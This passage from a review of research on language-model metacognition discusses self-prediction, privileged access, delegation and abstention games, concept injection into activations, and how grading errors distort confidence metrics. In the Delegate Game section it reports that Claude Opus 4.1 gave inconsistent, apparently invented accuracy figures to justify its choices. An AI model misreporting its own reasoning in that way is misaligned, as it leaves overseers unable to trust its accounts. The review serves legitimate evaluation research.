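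A predictor can also use cues other than topic. Guessing on a two-option question succeeds half the time, so a predictor can learn to expect success on that format. It can also learn which kinds of question have incomplete answer keys. For example, if a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" is marked wrong. Seo and colleagues also criticise a dataset called SelfAware, which tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The expected response doesn't depend on what the model knows, so the task requires reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

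Subtracting the question-only score from the full score is a useful check for self-awareness, but it measures it only roughly. AUROC values aren't additive, and gaining six points is harder from 0.83 than from 0.58. The small model used for the question-only score will also miss some cues in the question, which then get counted as self-awareness. A larger model would catch more of them, but it would also know more of the answers.

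### Removing the cues statistically

Another approach is to measure the cues and calculate how much of the relationship between confidence and correctness remains after controlling for them. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), which studies whether models delegate the right questions, accounts for topic, question length, human-rated difficulty and, where possible, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

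With a single cue, such as how easy people find each question, the calculation is

partial correlation = (*r*₁ − *r*₂ × *r*₃) ÷ √[(1 − *r*₂²) × (1 − *r*₃²)]

where *r*₁ is the correlation between confidence and correctness, *r*₂ is the correlation between confidence and easiness, and *r*₃ is the correlation between correctness and easiness. If these are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.10 ÷ 0.69 = 0.14. About two-thirds of the apparent self-knowledge has gone.

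The 0.14 could be too high or too low. The calculation removes only the cues that the researcher thought of and measured well, so the effects of other cues may remain. It can also remove real monitoring. If a model knows little medieval history, and its confidence falls because it fails to retrieve the answers, controlling for topic removes part of that fall as though the word "medieval" had caused it.

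### The second-model test

Researchers don't need to list the cues in a question if they compare two models. They give models A and B the same record of which questions A got right and wrong, then have both predict A's results on new questions. Both can use the record and anything in the question. If A still predicts its own results better than B does, and B is otherwise as good a predictor, A probably has privileged access to something about its own state.

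Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test with two models of similar size. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own results and each other's on MMLU exam questions, without seeing the answers. The AUROC of each prediction was:

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

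Someone who looked only at the first column would conclude that Qwen has privileged access, since it beats Llama by 0.031. But Qwen also predicts Llama slightly better than Llama predicts itself, by 0.006, so part of its lead must come from being a better predictor in general. Averaging the two self-prediction advantages cancels out that general skill:

(0.031 − 0.006) ÷ 2 = 0.0125

This advantage is small, and the sampling error of a single AUROC on a test of about 3,500 questions is already about 0.01. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that either model had information about itself that the other could not infer.

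Xiao and colleagues instead emphasise the share of correct predictions, which was 77.6% when Llama predicted itself and 78.2% when Qwen predicted Llama. Like raw agreement, this figure is uninformative here, because always predicting that Llama would answer correctly would score about 78.3%, Llama's accuracy on MMLU.

When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.875 against 0.788. Qwen has more knowledge of the correct answers, so it can check Llama's answers. A fair test of privileged access should therefore hide the answers or use models with equal knowledge.

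If self-knowledge adds so little, a predictor trained on the records of several models should work as well as one trained on a single model's. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the combined records of eight models, this time letting the predictor see the answers. Its AUROC was 0.890 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.865 for Gemma3-27B, compared with 0.857 and 0.811 for predictors that also saw the answers but were trained only on the model in question. The combined predictor also worked on models outside its training set, but it transferred less well to new sets of questions. Much of what it learned was probably what makes questions hard and answers doubtful, which tends to be similar across models.

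### The dispute over privileged access

The best-known early evidence for privileged access comes from testing whether models can predict their own behaviour, rather than whether they can tell if their answers will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about hypothetical outputs, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They trained each model on tens of thousands of such questions about itself, trained other models on the same facts about that model, and tested them all on new kinds of prompt.

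Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. General ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More training data didn't close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

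In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept describing the old behaviour.

They suggest that the model runs part of the computation that would produce its answer, then reads off the second character. This would explain why self-prediction failed when the output was long, as when the model had to predict the name of the main character in a story it would write. It also limits what the result implies about metacognitive monitoring, because whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, and simulating a wrong answer doesn't reveal that it is wrong. On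 another practical question, GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged (76.5% against 74.5%).

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so one may be bad at predicting the other for reasons unrelated to introspection. A better comparison would be a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They tested 21 open models without any special training. For pairs of sentences, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to each with its answer when asked which was better English. They then checked whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of similar models.

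Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar models, but they found no extra advantage when the answers were compared with the model's own probabilities. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model.

That low correlation is stronger evidence than the missing advantage, because controlling for similarity between models can hide the ability the researchers are looking for. If model A reported its own preferences perfectly, its reports would match model B's preferences exactly as well as A's actual preferences do. A's match with itself would then lie on the general trend, and no extra advantage would appear. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might give a positive result.

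A second dispute concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, described a model correctly inferring its own temperature from its writing and called this a minimal example of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposed comparing such reports with those of a second model that sees the same prompt and text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that the second model inferred the temperature just as well. The reports also followed the style of the text, so a model that had written a "crazy" sentence on request generally reported a high temperature regardless of the real setting.

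Later results remain divided. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own and each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark for introspection and concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. Like Binder and colleagues' work, both papers study models' behaviour more than the correctness of their answers.

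Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) return to correctness in *Masked by Consensus* and question how much a null result proves. Model B may predict A's errors from whether it knows the answer itself, which works because models tend to fail on the same questions. The three models they tested, compared in pairs, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and about 75% of mathematics questions.

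Researchers trained probes on each model's activations to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. Across all questions, the target's own activations had little or no advantage over another model's. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the target's activations were about 5% better for facts but still had no advantage for mathematics. This difference makes sense if models store different facts but the same calculations are difficult for all of them.

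The 5% advantage suggests that the activations contain information specific to each model, but the advantage would be smaller in practice. Exactly one of the two models answers each selected question correctly, so any information in the second model's activations about its own success leads to the wrong prediction about the first. A user asking ordinary questions would rarely notice the difference between the probes. Like other probe results, this one doesn't establish that the models use the information when they judge themselves.

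### Tracking accuracy or consistency

Training usually improves a model's confidence estimates, but the improvement could come from learning about the questions or from learning to read its own internal state. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families to predict their own accuracy before answering, to try to distinguish between the two.

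The researchers used five versions of three multiple-choice datasets: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) with four or ten options, MedMCQA (medicine) with four, and a set of arithmetic problems with four or ten. They split each dataset by topic, using about 90% for training and the rest for testing. For example, the medical models trained on surgery and pharmacology, among other fields, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and dermatology. The researchers also chose topics that kept accuracy similar on the training and test sets, so that a change in difficulty would not be mistaken for a change in metacognition.

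Before training, confidence was measured by asking each model for its percentage chance of being right. Across models and datasets, the average correlation between these percentages and accuracy on the test topics was 0.04, or almost zero. After training, it was 0.73. Some of this increase may come from a change in method, because the trained confidence came from a probe added to the model instead of a stated percentage. The change in method does not affect the more interesting part of the study, which examined what the trained confidence was tracking.

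Accuracy here is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. The alternative is output consistency, or how concentrated the model's answers are, whether or not they are right:

consistency = 1 − *H* ÷ log *M*

*M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. The table gives four invented cases in which A is the correct answer.

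| | A | B | C | D | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably right | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Reliably wrong | 1% | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Torn between two | 49% | 49% | 1% | 1% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The first two cases have the same consistency but opposite results. Consistently wrong answers are fairly rare for a good model, so consistency is a decent proxy for accuracy. But users most need a warning about these errors, because asking again will produce the same mistake.

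On the medical test topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. In arithmetic with four options, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely the test resembles the training data. The arithmetic test contained easy multiplications, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and easy additions, whereas philosophy is not much like any of the MMLU-Pro training subjects. When models trained on arithmetic took the medical and academic tests, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all 38,581 test questions, confidence also moved closer to consistency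 as questions resembled the training data less (correlation 0.49).

The models' confidence learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. On the medical and academic datasets, it eventually matched accuracy almost perfectly for the training questions, but on new topics it continued to follow consistency. This suggests that the models learned which familiar questions they got right, much as an outsider could from a list of results. Yax and colleagues call this "third-person" metacognition, and they call following consistency "first-person". If they are right, the confidence that best matches accuracy is the less introspective kind.

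One objection is that consistency is easy to read from a model's final layer, where the model is about to choose an answer. The researchers repeated the study with the probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on the medical and academic topics. In arithmetic, it had followed accuracy much more closely than consistency, but it no longer did. The overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. So the result does not depend on placing the probe next to the output.

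The study does not establish that following consistency requires privileged access. An outsider might also predict when a model will settle on one answer, because models tend to answer consistently when a question involves a widely known fact or a popular misconception. Yax and colleagues did not test this by training a second model to predict the first one's consistency. The models they studied were also fairly small and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

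Evaluators should test confidence on topics far from the training data and examine reliably wrong answers separately. A high overall correlation can hide these answers, as it did for Qwen3.5-9B in medicine.

### Planting a concept in the activations

Researchers can avoid questions of fact by changing a model's internal state and asking it to report the change. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) credits the method to Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, who devised it in 2025. To plant the concept "bread", for example, a researcher finds the pattern of activations associated with the word, adds it to the model's activations during an unrelated task, and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual.

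According to IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 appeared to notice concepts injected into their activations about one time in five. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the paper on these experiments, calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". VentureBeat quotes Lindsey as saying the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because such a task had never appeared in the models' training.

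A success rate of one in five means little without a false-alarm rate, and VentureBeat reports that some versions of the models often claimed to detect a planted concept when there was none. Naming the concept does not prove that the model detected it either, since adding the pattern for "bread" may by itself make the model more likely to produce the word "bread".

Asking where the change occurred is a cleaner test. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, note that planting a pattern can push models towards answering Yes, which spoils a simple "Did you notice anything?" They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and changed its activations for every word in one of them:

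new activation = old activation + α × *r* × *v*

Here *v* is the direction of the change, *r* is the typical size of the model's activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. The text stayed the same, so the model could not identify the altered sentence from its wording. With α = 4, the model identified the right sentence 89.6% of the time when the change was at the first layer, but only 37.7% when it was at a later layer. Guessing would give 11.1%. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found the same dependence on depth. Its models located one altered sentence among ten with up to 88% accuracy, but only when researchers made the change in the early layers.

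To measure how hard the task was, Rubin and colleagues then trained a probe to find the altered sentence. It succeeded 99.1% of the time. Early in the model's training, the probe already scored 98.3% while the model was still performing at chance. Even before training, with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%. A change this large leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model can learn to report it without being able to inspect its own computation in general.

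Accuracy on a knowledge test is irrelevant in these experiments because the researcher decides what the correct report is. Memorised answers don't help the model, and when the text is held fixed, neither does the apparent difficulty of a question. But the experiments measure whether a model can detect an artificial disturbance, not whether it can judge what it knows. A false belief learned in training is not a disturbance. If the model assigns 97% probability to the wrong option, its activations may look normal, and being able to find altered sentences would not help it notice the error.

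## What do tests of decisions show that stated confidence does not?

Tests of decisions let researchers study how a model uses its judgement of itself, which is called metacognitive control. A model can state its confidence without using it, but in these tests it has to make a choice, such as whether to answer a question or pass it on. The better option depends on how likely the model is to be right. A bad decision can be hard to interpret, because the model may have misjudged its chance of being right, or judged it well and failed to act on that judgement.

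### From animals to language models

Ackerman, who presented two such tests at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, avoids self-reports because models are trained on so many human descriptions of introspection that they can produce convincing ones from memory. Animals can't report on themselves, so researchers give them a perceptual or memory task of varying difficulty and let them opt out of some trials. An animal that mostly declines the trials it would have failed probably has some information about its chances of success.

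zxsimon compares this approach to revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people want from what they buy. What a choice reveals depends on the payoffs. Suppose a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and skipping the question earns 1. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 points on average, which is better than skipping when *p* is above 0.5. A skip therefore implies confidence below 50%, but only if the model is trying to maximise its average score. A model that dislikes skipping may answer at 20% confidence, and its choice will look the same as one made at 90%.

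### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise the total number of questions that it and a simulated teammate get right. It first sees 50 earlier questions, with its own answers and a record of which ones the teammate got right. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate. Ackerman tested 17 models on 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. A baseline test without a teammate had established which questions each model could answer.

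A model that uses its confidence should answer the questions it got right at baseline and delegate the others. The main measure is the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer, controlling for visible signs of difficulty. These signs included the controls described in the previous section, the type of answer required, and the share of characters that weren't letters, which is high in questions full of formulas. Many models had a correlation clearly above zero, but the highest for any model on any question set was about 0.3.

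Comparing the models' decisions with correctness may understate how well they used their confidence, because confidence is an imperfect guide to correctness. The AUROC of their baseline token probabilities was only about 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore repeated the analysis with the entropy of the baseline answer probabilities, which is low when a model strongly favours one option. This only worked for multiple-choice questions and models whose token probabilities were available. The strongest partial correlation was nearly 0.5.

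The entropy result shows that some models' decisions follow their uncertainty, but it does not show that those decisions follow the models' knowledge. Entropy measures how consistent a model's outputs are, so a model that delegated strictly by entropy would never delegate the questions on which it most consistently gives the same wrong answer.

Ackerman also asked the models for their stated confidence on the same questions. Stated confidence was more closely related to the visible signs of difficulty, while decisions in the game were usually more closely related to entropy. This is the most direct evidence that decisions can show something self-reports do not, although the difference is one of degree. Visible signs were often as good at predicting delegation as correctness or entropy, and nearly 30% of the signs that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several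 models delegated more of the factual questions with numeric answers, although they were better than average at those.

The correlations could also have a mechanical explanation. The model outputs either an answer or a letter that means "delegate", so it could output a strongly favoured answer instead of the letter without assessing its confidence. In a control version, selected models first chose only whether to answer, then saw the question again if they had chosen to. The correlations were smaller but generally remained.

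### Reluctance to delegate

Some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had a perfect record. OpenAI's models were biased towards answering in all but one of 16 combinations of model, question set and presentation. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which Ackerman suggests may explain its weak result.

The table shows how reluctance can hide good monitoring. It compares two invented models that would each get 50 of 100 questions right.

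| | Right, answered | Right, delegated | Wrong, answered | Wrong, delegated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant model | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Willing model | 31 | 19 | 19 | 31 | 0.24 |

Suppose a reluctant model can identify every question it will get wrong but delegates only five of them, while a willing model delegates freely but its judgement is right only 62% of the time. Their correlations are almost the same, so a weak correlation in the Delegate Game can occur with anything from poor to perfect monitoring.

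The decisions were rarely useful. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised its team's accuracy above that of the better partner, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. Most teams would have done better if the stronger partner had answered every question.

The models' explanations don't clear up the ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices unprompted. One explanation gave its accuracy on the earlier questions as 22% and another gave it as 64%, although the model had received no feedback on its own answers. It seemed to choose a figure that fitted its decision.

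### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its previous answer was wrong (whether or not it was), and has to give a different one. It can't see the previous answer, so it has to predict that answer to avoid repeating it.

Models change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes. To allow for this, Ackerman used a neutral prompt that described the previous response as "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. The score is

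normalised lift = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) ÷ (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375. A lift of 1 would mean that it changed every answer in the game. Most recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

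A model could also raise its change rate without anticipating anything. Ackerman checked three such strategies, using multiple-choice questions and models that reveal token probabilities:

- **Choosing at random.** This would produce chance accuracy on the questions the model originally got wrong. Every model with a raised change rate did better than that.
- **Choosing an implausible option.** A model doing this would avoid its original second choice. Most models picked their second choice more often than chance, but Ackerman couldn't rule this strategy out for several, including Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode.
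- **Adding randomness.** This would spread the answer probabilities more widely than at baseline. They were more spread out for Grok 3, Qwen 3 and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had a raised change rate on both question sets that none of these strategies could explain.

The Second Chance Game requires a model to predict its output rather than judge whether it is correct, so it is closer to Binder and colleagues' experiments than to a test of confidence. The models that did best came from the family that was reluctant to delegate, and Ackerman concludes that this game and the delegation game measure separate skills. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. A person simulating their own response would find it easiest to avoid the answers they were surest of, so the models may be doing something other than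 simulation.

Grok 3 shows that a model can produce its earlier answer without using it. When it delegated short-answer factual questions, it sometimes gave, unprompted, the answer it would have chosen, and this often matched its baseline answer. But its change rate on these questions did not rise in the Second Chance Game.

### Confidence and the threshold for acting

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Google DeepMind researchers divide the decision to abstain into two stages, in which the model forms a confidence signal and then compares it with a threshold. If the signal is good but the threshold is badly placed, the model has a control problem that better monitoring would not fix.

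GPT-4o answered 63.7% of 1,000 four-option factual questions correctly. When it could also abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong, and abstained on 566. Its token probability in the first round predicted abstention much better than the difficulty or wording of the question did. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Four models abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions, and a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, was excluded because it abstained on only 4%.

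GPT-4o appears to have left much of the available information unused when deciding which questions to answer. It declined more than half of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence is normally distributed with the same variance for right and wrong answers, a user who kept the same share of answers, but chose those with the highest token probabilities, would have got about 94% right. Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

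To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence one. This supports a causal link, but some of the effect comes from how the researchers derived the patterns. They compared trials with a large or small gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. Adding the high-confidence pattern would therefore tend to make the model less likely to choose that option, regardless of the pattern's other effects.

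Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. This partly answers zxsimon's worry that a model's reported confidence may be unrelated to what it does next. The result is a little surprising, because stated confidence was worse than token probability at predicting which answers were right.

### Making one kind of error costly

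Servajean and Servajean tested whether models move their threshold when the stakes change. They reused the three models, two-choice tasks and numbers of sentences from their meta-d' experiments, but warned the model of a high risk for one answer, the other or neither.

If a model is warned that calling a sentence "positive" is risky, it should do so only when the evidence is strong, so its decision criterion, *c*, should rise. If it is warned that "negative" is the risky answer, *c* should fall. GPT-5's criterion was above 0.6 after one warning and below −0.6 after the other in all three tasks. For a model with a d' of 2, raising *c* from 0 to 0.6 reduces the share of negative sentences called positive from 16% to 5%, and the share of positive sentences correctly identified from 84% to 66%.

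Across all models and tasks, 25 of 27 comparisons between prompts showed a statistically significant shift in the right direction, although three of the shifts may have been too small to matter. The two exceptions were one comparison for Mistral on speech or writing and one for DeepSeek on missing words.

A model could follow the warning crudely, by switching some of its "positive" answers to "negative" at random. This would also raise *c*, but in the example above it would reduce d' from 2 to about 1.4. Servajean and Servajean found no clear, meaningful change in d' in 23 of the 27 comparisons. The models must therefore have mostly changed their answers to sentences for which the evidence was weak, as well-guided control requires. The main exception was GPT-5 on missing words, where d' differed by as much as 41% between prompts.

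The results show that a model's threshold can depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 was the most reluctant model in the Delegate Game but adjusted consistently here, so its reluctance may be a default that explicit stakes could change. This comparison is loose because Ackerman tested a non-thinking version. The experiment does not establish that the models judged their own answers, since a graded sense of how positive a sentence is would be enough to produce these results, and Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether the models truly monitor themselves.

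### Keeping, withdrawing and betting

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 items covering learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive functions and help-seeking. After giving an answer, the model had two decisions to make: keep the answer or withdraw it, and bet on its being right or decline the bet. The main score is

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

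This score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, with "keep" in place of "I know". A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws them all scores zero.

Cacioli classified eight models as selective, with an average withdraw delta of at least 15 percentage points over the first five tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39.4 points. Five other models, including four Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on each task, even on the four tasks where all its scored answers were right. The remaining models fell between these groups. Accuracy and withdraw delta were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16, although Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted.

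Some of these scores depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a delta of 93 points on the executive-function task, where its accuracy implies that it got two of 88 items wrong. Without that task, its average would fall from 39.4 to 26 points. DeepSeek R1 had no wrong answers on four tasks, so its delta there is undefined. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it doubted the right answers it withdrew or was confident in them.

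Cacioli says that keeping every answer is consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model that detects its errors and ignores them behaves the same way as one that never detects them. Keeping every answer may also be a reasonable policy. Gemini 3 Flash got about 96% of items right on the four tasks scored by accuracy, and the sample questions set no penalty for keeping a wrong answer. The results on six deliberately misleading items are more worrying, because 17 of the 20 models got all six wrong and still kept and bet on every answer.

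The help-seeking task has a similar problem. On each item, a model could answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for at most half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor but do not regulate. But under these rules, answering directly is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about nine times in ten, so answering directly almost every time was close to the best available policy. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Cacioli credits with both monitoring and regulating, took hints on 14% of items and scored lower than Sonnet (0.803 against 0.910).

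### Revising beliefs under disagreement

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested how 35 models revise their conclusions. The benchmark has 130 cases, such as medical diagnoses and code reviews, each with five claims to assess. A model first analyses the case alone. It then reviews its analysis using a checklist, identifying its least certain claim, the strongest counter-argument and any contradictions. Finally, it sees its original analysis, the views of eight other AI models and a summary of the consensus. Comparing the stages separates the revisions a model makes on its own from the effect of social pressure.

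The overall score combines how well the model adjusts its confidence, how it responds to pressure and how well it explains its reasoning. Among the 34 models that finished every case, scores ranged from 49.4 to 62.2, with Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring highest. The scores do not measure error detection, because 100 of the cases deliberately have no single right answer. When tested with and without the checklist, five models revised 96% of their claims with it and 37% without it, which suggests they were following the prompt more than looking selectively for weak claims.

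Abtahi and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at evaluating reasoning but no better at control, which here means adjusting their strategy and resisting unjustified pressure. Both scores come from AI judges' ratings of the models' written responses. The published scores for the two families they use as examples don't support the conclusion:

| Model | Evaluation | Control |
|---|---|---|
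| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-3N (4B) | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | 69.7 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 72.9 | 80.1 |
| Gemma-4 (31B) | 62.3 | 69.7 |

Control rises whenever evaluation rises, and both fall for Gemma-4. The judges' ratings of the four abilities were also highly correlated across models (0.79 to 0.94), so the benchmark may mostly measure one general quality of the writing.

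A follow-up with 11 models is more informative because it changes one thing at a time. On 30 cases with known answers, Abtahi and colleagues reversed the consensus figures but left the other models' arguments unchanged. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash moved by only 0.2 points, while those of Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen3-8B moved by 11.6 and 7.3. Mistral and Qwen seem to have followed the majority more than the arguments, which their stated confidence alone would not show.

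### Knowing a weakness and acting on it

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) makes the strongest claim of a gap between monitoring and control. The benchmark tests 16 models through five kinds of behaviour: betting points on an answer, skipping a question, choosing between an easier and a harder one, using tools, and hedging in ordinary prose. The main experiment uses 597 two-part tasks, in which a model can attempt each part, use a tool or defer. The score is the confident failure rate, which is the share of parts in the model's weak subjects that it attempted and got wrong.

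Wang compared four conditions. The last two columns below cover 11 of the models and all subjects. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published results.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts attempted | Accuracy on attempted parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| Scores plus an instruction to use them | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
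| Outside system enforces limits | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

Showing the models their own scores did not help them, while the outside system reduced confident failures by 76%. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, not monitoring. But the outside system makes the decision for the model, and a part the model doesn't attempt can't count as a confident failure, so the large drop is mostly a consequence of the design. The size of the drop is also somewhat uncertain, because counting missing responses as wrong reduces it to about 56%.

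The instruction is a better test because the model still decides whether to defer. It reduced confident failures by nine percentage points, but accuracy on the attempted parts barely changed. The models' threshold shifted, so they deferred more often, but they became little better at selecting what to defer.

The evidence that the models knew their weaknesses is also weak. The "MIRROR gap", which Wang treats as a measure of self-knowledge, is the difference between a model's accuracy when betting and when answering normally. Comparing two accuracies doesn't show whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The five behaviours also mostly failed to identify the same questions as hard, with average correlations between −0.06 and 0.36 in the eight models that had enough data. Some of the apparent failures of control may therefore be failures of monitoring.

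A clearer way to separate noticing an error from correcting it is to supply the warning and see whether the model can use it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) did this with open models of up to 14.7 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence did not reflect errors in their reasoning as they worked. When the researchers located an error and inserted words expressing uncertainty there, the models could repair it, so the fault lay in noticing errors.

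The researchers offer three possible explanations for the missing signal. After writing a step, a model may be committed to continuing as if the step were correct. It may be unable to detect errors without outside prompting. Or it may register the uncertainty internally but fail to express it as a number, in which case stated confidence would not reveal it. Giving the model a chance to go back and revise, without asking for a number or pointing to the error, would help test the last explanation.

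## What else can distort the measurement?

Every statistic so far compares a model's confidence with whether its answers were right. A program usually grades the answers, and grading mistakes can look like differences in metacognition. This happened in Cacioli's study of four open models and 224,000 answers, whose main finding changed twice.

The first version used the M-ratio, which is undefined for open-ended questions. The second used metacognitive information, the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes, and this reversed the comparison between models. Less accurate models now appeared to have more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and metacognitive information. For the third version, Cacioli compared the automatic scorer with human graders and found that it had marked correct answers wrong, more often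 for some models than for others. With corrected grades, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, a second set of factual questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim that the two were inversely related.

### How wordy answers became a metacognitive difference

The scorer accepted an answer if it matched the answer key or had a spelling similarity to it of at least 0.85. Similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. If the key is "Chicago" and a model writes "He comes from Chicago", the similarity is 2 × 7 ÷ (7 + 21) = 0.50, so the scorer marks a correct answer wrong.

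A wordy model therefore has more of its correct answers marked wrong than a terse one. Suppose two models each get 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the scorer marks wrong 30% of the wordy model's correct answers and 10% of the terse one's. The wordy model's measured accuracy would be 42% and the terse model's 54%.

Rejecting long answers can raise a metacognition score if those answers also have lower token probability, which Cacioli used as the confidence signal. The loss of accuracy doesn't raise the score by itself. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones are long. Its confidence is high for every short answer and low for every long one, so its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The table shows what happens if the scorer rejects all the long answers.

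| | Right, high confidence | Right, low confidence | Wrong, high confidence | Wrong, low confidence | Accuracy | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grading | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 60% | 0.50 |
| Scorer rejects long answers | 300 | 0 | 200 | 500 | 30% | 0.86 |

The model's accuracy halves, and its AUROC rises from chance to a level that would normally count as good, because its confidence now predicts which answers the scorer will reject.

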